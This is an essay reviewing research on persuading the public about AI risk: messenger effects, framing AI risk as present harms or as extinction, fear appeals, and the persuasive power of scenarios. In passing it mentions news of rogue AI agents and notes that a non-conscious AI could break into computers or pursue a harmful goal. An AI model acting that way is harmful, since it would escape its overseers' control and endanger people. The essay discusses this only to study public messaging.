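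An endorsement that reaches everyone can reduce support overall even if it persuades the messenger's strongest supporters. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 14,946 US adults in October 2020 about a vaccine that was not yet available. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they would probably take it. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 percentage points overall but raised it among strong Republicans. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with similar effects in both parties. When Fauci and Trump endorsed the vaccine together, Trump's negative effect disappeared.

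Suppose an endorsement raises support by 5 points among the 30% of people who admire the endorser, lowers it by 10 points among the 40% who dislike him, and has no effect on the rest. Overall support falls by 2.5 points (0.3 × 5 − 0.4 × 10). If a campaign could show the endorsement only to his admirers, it would get the gain without the loss. A partisan messenger is therefore most useful where the campaign can choose its audience, such as on a conservative radio programme, and riskiest in a national broadcast.

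By April 2021, many willing Americans had already been vaccinated, and Baxter-King and colleagues tested endorsements on 7,249 unvaccinated people. No endorser, including Trump, clearly increased overall willingness to be vaccinated. Barack Obama's endorsement reduced willingness by 10.9 points and Joe Biden's by 9.7, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The Democrats who remained unvaccinated may have felt little loyalty to their party, or may have thought that a vaccine needing so much promotion must be flawed. An in-group messenger can therefore fail to persuade the group's most resistant members.

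These experiments all measured intentions, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They randomly chose which counties with low vaccination rates received the advertisements.

The average county that received the advertisements had an estimated 103 more vaccinations, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. That would be roughly one vaccination for every dollar spent. However, the plausible range runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more, so the advertisements may have had no effect. The central estimate also looks high, because it implies that a 27-second clip led about 1.7% of its six million viewers to get vaccinated, while earlier research found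 that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour.

Larsen and colleagues found a stronger response in counties where Trump's share of the vote was lower, though still generally large. The people who most admire a messenger are therefore not always the easiest for that messenger to persuade. The counties most loyal to Trump may have had more people who had firmly decided against the vaccine.

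### When the messenger made little difference

Choosing messengers by broad demographic group did not help in the experiment by Reddinger and colleagues. The 2,621 unvaccinated participants were Black, Latino, conservative, religious or parents, and many belonged to more than one of these groups. Each read ten messages about a vaccine, some of them matched at random to the participant's identity. A Black participant might see a photograph of Kizzy Corbett, a Black scientist who helped develop a COVID-19 vaccine, instead of one of Fauci. A Catholic might read an endorsement of the vaccine from the Pope.

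Each extra matched message raised the chance that a participant was "highly likely" to take the vaccine by about a third of a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that people don't necessarily regard someone who shares a category with them as an authority on vaccines. A later analysis of the data found that Fauci's endorsement reduced conservatives' intentions to take the vaccine. His endorsement had helped across parties in October 2020, but after the election Trump had begun to criticise him strongly, so a messenger's usefulness can change within months.

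People resist some messages no matter who delivers them. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that among 1,915 participants, advice to change personal behaviour reduced willingness to act on climate change, whether the advice came from a climate scientist or an unnamed source.

One experiment on messengers did concern AI, though only its effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 US participants good news, bad news or no news about that effect. The news came from either a scientist or a journalist reporting on scientists' findings. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

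Good news raised the average rating by 20.4 points from the scientist and 20.7 from the journalist. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The messenger detectably affected only one of more than a dozen outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator that uses AI. With so many comparisons, chance could easily have produced that difference.

The experiment shows that a message's content can matter far more than whether a scientist or a journalist delivers it. It is weak evidence about in-group messengers, because few participants would have regarded either as one of their own. Both sources also relied on scientific findings, so switching between them did not change who had done the research.

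Plain information also compares well with endorsements in the vaccine research. When Baxter-King and colleagues told people in June 2021 that the CDC recommended masks indoors only for the unvaccinated, support for that policy rose by 6 points, with similar gains in both parties. Telling people about stricter advice in September raised support by only 1.5 points, again with no partisan difference. These modest gains did not require a different messenger for each party.

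### How concern about AI became partisan

Matching the messenger to the audience's party would have mattered less for AI in 2023, because liberals and conservatives were about equally worried. By September 2026 YouGov found a clear difference:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September that asked more broadly how serious the risks of AI were. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. "Very serious" is a stricter standard than "concerned", and the question was not about extinction, so the 29% does not mean that conservatives' concern had fallen since the earlier survey.

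The gap is still much smaller than the one on climate change. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites research in which 83% of Democrats wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 22% of Republicans. More than four in ten conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, so a messenger would find many conservatives already worried.

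Trump, now president again, has given his supporters mixed cues. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

In early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails for AI, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His tone therefore changed more than his position on regulation.

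### Whether leaders caused the split

Trump's "hoax" remark almost certainly did not create the gap between liberals and conservatives, because YouGov had published its comparison by 15 September, the day after he made the remark. The later survey came after the remark, but without responses to the same question from a week or two earlier, nobody can tell how much the remark contributed to Republicans' answers.

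Cues from leaders could still have contributed over a longer period. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration has favoured rapid development since. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI because a president they oppose was promoting it, much as rural voters reacted against the Green New Deal's name. The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced* argues that a similar process occurred on climate change, where liberal leaders' statements helped drive Republicans away.

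Conservatives' steady level of concern is harder to interpret. They may have ignored three years of news about AI, or the news may have worried them as much as it worried liberals, but reassurance from their own leaders cancelled the increase. Either would produce figures like 45% followed by 44%.

Alternatively, opinion may have moved first. Liberals may have distrusted large technology companies more to begin with, and politicians may have responded to what their voters already thought. Two surveys three years apart cannot separate these explanations. Monthly surveys with the same questions could show whether Republicans' concern changed after Trump's statements in September, October and November. Researchers could test his influence more directly by showing one randomly chosen group of Republicans his "hoax" remark and another his remark about guardrails, then asking both about the risk.

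### Who warns conservatives, religious groups and security officials

People who want to reach conservatives about AI no longer have to rely on AI researchers or on company executives, whom most Americans distrust. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably. The statement also made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban.

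The signatories included several people whom sceptical audiences might see as their own, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck are conservative commentators with large followings. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, advises the Pope on AI. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, was the highest-ranking US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put the total number of signatories at more than 50,000.

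Some of the same people signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Intelligibberish's blog post *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) lists the Congress of Christian Leaders and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, among the declaration's supporters. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders on the same side.

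People can support the same policy without agreeing about the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that these allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. According to Gizmodo, the October statement's reasons ranged from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction, so a person could sign it without thinking extinction likely. Bannon's listeners may end up wanting to restrain AI companies but no more worried about extinction than before.

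None of these experiments tested a warning about catastrophic AI risk from a conservative commentator, a religious leader or a military officer. Evidence from other subjects suggests different expectations for each. Republican leaders made Republicans take climate change somewhat more seriously, which is encouraging for Bannon and Beck, but neither of them leads the party. Their listeners also hear from President Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, opposes strict regulation and probably has more influence over most Republicans than either commentator does.

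The evidence is weaker for religious audiences. Hayhoe was one of four speakers in the climate videos, and nobody measured her effect separately. The vaccine experiment that included the Pope and the evangelical pastor Rick Warren found no benefit from matched messages for religious participants. Benanti may have more influence because he works on AI, whereas Warren is not an expert on vaccines, but that is a guess.

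In an experiment, military leaders made the public more likely to see climate change as a security threat. Mullen might do the same for AI, although the climate result gives little reason to expect that he would increase support for new laws. The experiment did not specifically recruit security officials, who may care more about whether a former colleague has seen relevant intelligence than about shared military service. Mullen retired in 2011, so they may doubt that he has seen it.

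Unlike a single in-group messenger, a long and varied list of names could show that people with opposed politics can reach the same conclusion, which makes a partisan motive less likely. But a conservative who sees Bannon's name may also see Rice's and Prince Harry's and take them as a reason to disagree. Trump and Fauci's joint endorsement of the vaccine avoided the harm that Trump's caused alone, but it also lost his particular appeal to Republicans. A campaign that wants both effects could publish the full list for a general audience and ask Beck to make the case separately on his own programme.

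## Framing AI risk by present harms or by extinction

A campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction has to decide whether to start with that risk or with harms that people find easier to picture, such as job losses or chatbots that harm children. This is a choice of frame, the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes.

Advocates of starting with present harms argue that the public acts only on dangers it recognises from everyday life, and that laws against those dangers would also make a catastrophe less likely. Advocates of naming extinction, such as Nate Soares, reply that governments will not prevent a disaster that nobody has plainly described to them. Researchers can test parts of this dispute, such as which messages lead people to sign a petition, but they cannot settle by survey whether it is honest to campaign on one danger mainly because one fears another.

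### Why extinction may be a poor place to start

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for emphasizing present harms. One of their arguments rests on terror management theory, according to which a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. They therefore expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI. The theory also looks less secure now because a project involving many laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic results. Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction reached more than 100 million people, so the subject does not drive everybody away, although reading a post takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

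Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare from 2021 to September 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people search for what is in the news, so these figures may reflect news coverage rather than which message would work best.

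Their survey in five countries is better evidence of what already worries people. Of the respondents, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

### A ranking of 18 messages

To compare frames directly, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The team wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

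Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

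Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first and still prompt few people to write to Congress. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which may make that theme the safer choice.

### How the ranking method works

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once and pick the most and least compelling. In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of times people saw it. The figures in this table are invented.

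| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Extinction | 2 | 8 | −0.6 |

With 18 messages, researchers show people many different sets of four and combine the answers. People find this easier than ranking all 18. It also forces them to choose, whereas on a rating scale they could give every message the highest rating.

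The drawback is that the scores are only relative. In the example they add up to zero, so some message has to do badly. The extinction message would score −0.6 whether all ten people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would ever sign anything.

An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. Two of the ten people found the extinction message most compelling, while nobody chose the fraud message. A campaign that wants broad agreement might still prefer the fraud message, but one that needs a few committed volunteers might do better with extinction, even though it ranks last on average.

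### Whether a preferred message changes minds

A reader may choose a message about jobs because she already agrees with it, in which case it has not changed her mind. To find out whether a message has an effect, researchers have to show it to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who did not see it.

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) shows that an argument for AI can be believable without raising support for it. Teneo, a communications consultancy, surveyed 2,004 UK adults in February 2026. A sixth of them saw no message, and the rest each read one of five arguments in favour of AI. One argument reassured readers that rules and testing could make AI safe. Of its readers, 63% found it believable and 60% found it relevant, among the highest ratings for any argument. Yet 45% of them supported using AI more, the same share as among people who saw no message. Only the argument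 that AI would improve public services, such as the National Health Service, clearly raised support, to 56%.

About 330 people read each argument, so Teneo could have missed an effect of a few points from the reassurance. The experiment also tested arguments for AI, not warnings about it. Its result is still a good reason not to assume that the messages people rate most highly are the ones that persuade them.

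Another weakness of the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues is that it used only three messages per theme. Chance had little effect on each message's score, because over a thousand respondents had 60 viewings each and every message appeared about 3,500 times. But one of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so low that the theme's average would have risen to about zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse.

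The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public pressure for AI regulation. Organisations like these have an interest in showing that their kind of campaign works. But the team takes extinction seriously and says early warnings of mortal danger moved people like them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

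The survey is also more than a year old and predates the 2026 news about rogue AI agents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that opinion has continued to change, at least in the UK.

### The British trial and other tests

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a closer test of the same question in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, gives some of the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

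Extinction came last again, with a different method and in a different country, so the American result is less likely to be a fluke. But the top theme scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures the harms relative to one another. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, and the real difference between the top and the bottom could be small.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signatures are better evidence than stated intentions, but the post gives only the total, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The lab had planned eight versions of the survey in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan, more than 400 people read each version, enough to detect a fairly large difference in signatures.

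The post's author thinks events outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march. A fairer comparison is with Pull The Plug, a British campaign that called a march in London for 5 December 2026 about misinformation, surveillance and data centres. Even then, a difference in turnout might reflect the different organisers or the ten months between the marches.

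The American ranking's six themes did not include environmental harms, so it could not show whether they would have ranked above jobs. But in the experiment on AI and the environment described earlier, Brodeur and colleagues found that bad news raised support for regulating AI and lowered support for subsidising it.

### Questions that favour catastrophe

Large-scale dangers rank much higher when researchers ask people about their worries or priorities. Teneo also asked which of six drawbacks of AI was the most important. The top answer, at 24%, was that AI might do "large-scale or irreversible harm" that nobody could predict. Fraud and abuse came next at 22%, and the loss of middle-income jobs got 15%. The top answer did not mention extinction, and it may have been popular partly because it was vague enough for people to read almost any fear into it.

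In *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, respondents chose their top three priorities for government action on AI. The most common choice was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Preventing extinction and reducing job losses were each among the top three for at least a quarter of respondents.

People also consider extinction important in general. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority.

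These results are compatible with the rankings. Someone can think that preventing a catastrophe is the government's most important task and still be more likely to sign a petition about a chatbot her son uses. She may feel powerless to do anything about the catastrophe herself, even though the government can. A frame that fails to start a mass movement could therefore still win support for a law once politicians have proposed one.

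### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics, such as Lennard, worry less about whether extinction warnings work than about whether they distract from AI's present harms. If attention is limited, people who hear that AI might kill everyone could stop caring about biased hiring software or fake images.

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

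This is good evidence that a reader can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time. It does not show whether a parliament or a newspaper, with limited time or space, can attend to both. Participants in the experiments also saw only a few headlines in a single sitting, which is very different from years of coverage.

Messages about present harms may be more likely to reduce concern about extinction than the other way round. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans, most of them in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The experiments compared explanations of how AI can repeat society's biases, and a control group read nothing. A message saying that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people produced a 6.5% increase in agreement that biased AI causes harm. A version that mentioned bias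 but not power had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

None of the messages mentioned extinction, so the experiments cannot show whether bias is a better frame than extinction. In interviews and focus groups, the researchers tried defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data but is not aware or conscious like a human. This seemed to reassure some participants who had feared that AI would take over. The FrameWorks Institute recommends the definition partly because people who are reassured pay more attention to what humans can control.

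The reassurance is misleading if the danger is real. A chess program beats people without being conscious, and an AI system would not need to be conscious to break into a computer or pursue a harmful goal. Anyone who believes AI could cause extinction should not use this definition to calm people, even if it helps them understand bias.

The main tests measured different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

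| Test | Messages compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, US | Six themes, including extinction | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
| Social Change Lab, UK | Several harms, including extinction | Willingness to act, and signatures on a petition |
| Hoes and Gilardi, US and UK | Catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits | Concern about each kind of risk |
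| FrameWorks Institute, US | Explanations of bias, with no mention of extinction | Beliefs about AI and support for regulation |
| Teneo, UK | Five arguments in favour of AI | Support for using AI more |

### Fear without a remedy

Extinction messages may do badly because they frighten people, or because they don't tell people what they can do about the risk. If fear is the problem, a campaigner should talk about something else, but if people lack something to do, she can keep the message and suggest an action.

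In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found some support for the idea that dire messages backfire. They gave students a news article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the grim ending increased doubt about global warming and the hopeful ending reduced it. Feinberg and Willer argue that a disaster that kills innocent people contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, and that it can be easier to doubt the disaster than to give up the belief.

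Extinction would kill every infant on Earth, so it contradicts the belief that the world is just as strongly as anything could. But the first experiment involved fewer than a hundred students, and the follow-up was smaller still. The result also depended on what participants already believed about justice, so it does not show that grim messages fail with everyone.

In a 2015 review of research on health warnings, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had received such a message would be further in the intended direction than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time. The messages worked better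 when they told people what they could do, and the team found no conditions in which they reliably backfired.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both how serious the threat seemed and how able people felt to deal with it. In the very few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The two reviews differ on whether fear is useless without a remedy, but both support including one.

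The communication scholar Kim Witte has explained why a remedy might matter so much. People first judge how serious a threat is and whether it applies to them. If the threat worries them, they ask whether they can take the recommended action and whether it would work. If both answers are yes, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they may reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

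In a 1960s experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus. Only about 3% of those who read a leaflet got vaccinated. When the researchers added a campus map showing the health centre and asked students to plan when they would go, the figure rose to about 28%. The students presumably knew where the health centre was, but the map gave them something specific to do about a general worry.

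Writing to a senator is as easy as getting a tetanus injection, but the injection protects the person who gets it almost completely, while one letter makes almost no difference to the chance of extinction. So even a clear request may fail the last part of Witte's test, unless people believe that many others will write too. A few hundred neighbours, however, can stop a local data centre and will know within months whether they have succeeded. This could explain the contrast between Pennsylvania and London without assuming that people cannot bear to think about death.

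Politicians may also respond differently from the public because they can do more about the risk. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, three staff at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A member of parliament who believes the warning can vote or put her name to a proposal, options that most of her constituents lack.

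Critics of Coxon's resignation posts complained that he had not said what people should do. Only governments could impose the temporary ban he suggested, so his posts gave readers no specific task like the one on the students' map, even though they reached an enormous audience when it was most likely to act. He could have asked readers to call their senators about the bill that Bernie Sanders promised.

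In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, looks at the same problem from the side of present harms. She thinks people are frustrated because companies present AI's spread as inevitable and give them no say in it. She describes small things anyone can do, such as not generating pointless images. These are easy but achieve little, so they would not pass Witte's test for extinction either.

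A British climate campaign has combined an alarming message with discussion and a request for action. Local groups show a 50-minute film of expert warnings, and the audience usually then discusses how to respond. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that the share of people extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% before the event to 83% after it, and 87% felt more motivated to act. Among those who answered the survey within 80 minutes of the event's start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those who answered after more than two hours.

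The audience grew more worried but did not give up. However, most were already extremely worried when they arrived, there was no comparison group, and those who stayed for the discussion may have been keener from the start. The film might have much less effect on people who had not chosen to come.

A better test of AI messages would randomly assign people a message about either jobs or extinction, with or without a specific request. If the request helped the extinction message more than the jobs message, the lack of a remedy would explain part of the extinction message's poor record. Trippenbach and colleagues did not vary the request, so their ranking cannot distinguish this explanation from a dislike of the subject.

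### Candour and effectiveness

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction has a reason to hesitate before using a message about protecting children from chatbots, even if it gets the most signatures. If her supporters later learn that extinction was her main concern, they may wonder what else she has not told them, and regaining their trust would be harder than replacing a badly chosen slogan.

A speaker can emphasize one harm over another without deceiving anyone. A doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking may talk about bad breath before cancer, because teenagers care about it more. That is honest if smoking does cause bad breath and the doctor answers truthfully when asked about cancer. By the same standard, a campaigner can honestly start with harm to children if she believes that harm is real, wants the law she is asking for, and says what she fears most when asked.

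Trippenbach and colleagues would probably accept this, since they have published their strategy. They want the public to demand protection from everyday harms, and they want campaigners to turn that demand into rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They also warn that public pressure could produce only age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction.

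Legislators can sometimes act on catastrophic risk without framing it as a present harm. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and a separate one, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But SB 53 is fairly mild, and a stronger law might need the kind of public pressure that warnings of extinction have not yet produced.

The published strategy also makes secrecy impractical. An opponent of a child safety bill could quote the paper and say that the bill's supporters are really trying to stop AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that out of every 1,000 readers, 120 sign a petition about children that leaves out the campaigners' main fear, 110 sign one that mentions both dangers, and 80 sign one about extinction alone. If the omission comes out, half of the 120 withdraw. On average, the petition about children then keeps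 more signatures than the one about extinction unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, but it keeps fewer than the one that mentions both if that chance is above one in six.

Mentioning both present and future dangers seems workable, and it leaves listeners no hidden motive to discover. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups with American liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026, recommended starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to a recent incident with an AI model, and ending with future catastrophes.

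This order may also help with people who reject the extinction argument. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post called the risk "massively overblown" and said they would not join a movement focused only on extinction, but would join one that cared about harms already visible.

Nobody appears to have measured how much trust a campaign group loses when people learn that it concealed its main concern. Researchers could show everyone the same message about AI and children from an invented campaign group. They could tell a third of readers at the start that the group's main concern is extinction, tell another third afterwards, and never tell the rest. If trust fell much further among people who found out afterwards than among those who knew from the start, campaigners would have a practical reason to be candid as well as a moral one.

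## Concrete scenarios and real incidents

People will soon ask a campaigner who warns of catastrophe how exactly it would happen. She can answer with a hypothetical scenario or a real incident. A scenario gives listeners something to picture, but they may believe it for poor reasons or dismiss it as a film plot. Real incidents are harder to dismiss but are usually much smaller than the disaster she fears.

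### Why added detail persuades

Every detail in a scenario about the future has to come true for the whole scenario to happen. If a disaster requires three steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A fourth step at 50% would reduce it to about 6%. Ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening.

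People often think two events together are more probable than one of them alone, a mistake that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. For an article published in 1983, they asked some people to estimate the chance of an outcome and others to estimate the chance of the same outcome together with a cause. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

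| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and relations break off: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

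The forecasters were attending a professional congress in Istanbul, and many had used scenarios in their work. Their training did not protect them.

The cause persuades people because it explains the outcome. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the problem paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which couldn't explain it.

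The forecasters who read only about the break in relations may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of a way it might happen, so those who read about Poland did not necessarily guess too high. A plausible story can correct an estimate or inflate it, and these experiments do not show which happened.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability, partly because people also underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a disaster had 20 independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of it happening would be about 18%. Someone who considered the routes one at a time might find each one far-fetched and conclude that there was little to worry about.

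Giving a probability for each route can make this worse. In one experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could cause it, and others saw the list with each kind's share of that chance, such as 8%. Across 13 experiments, giving a small probability for each cause made the outcome seem less likely, even when people had also seen the total. Earlier research had found that a list of causes without numbers usually makes an outcome seem more likely. Since both formats can shift people's estimates, a speaker who tells one story should also say how likely she thinks the disaster is by any route.

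Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Students who also had to explain the imagined result gave much the same answers, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

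Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) describes students who imagined catching an invented illness. This made the illness seem more likely if its symptoms were familiar, like aching muscles, but less likely if they were obscure, like an inflamed liver. By that logic, a story about AI stealing passwords should persuade more people than one about microscopic machines taking people apart.

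### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. Estimates of its audience range from over 80 million to more than 100 million. According to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, the director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted something closer to a public service announcement, without stirring performances or rousing music.

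Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a success that changed public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but the study they rely on supports a narrower claim. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient to respondents, and they were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also had less faith that their own political actions could help, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one.

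This fits the research on frightening messages that offer no remedy. David Gergen, then the White House communications director, had complained that the film showed the horror of nuclear war without addressing how to prevent it. He had a political reason to complain, but Schofield and Pavelchak's results suggest he had a point.

Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around it, but other news may have contributed. In the week of the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

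Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on nuclear weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same, and records of calls and letters to politicians and campaign groups showed no new antinuclear movement. The only surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had said on ABC straight after the film that American policy was meant to prevent such a war, but the interviews may have come too soon for many people to have absorbed his argument.

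The larger claims about the film's influence depend on its effect on Reagan. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), David Craig, a television producer and scholar, thinks public opinion shifted only slightly but credits the film with reversing Reagan's policy. Lowry writes in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War.

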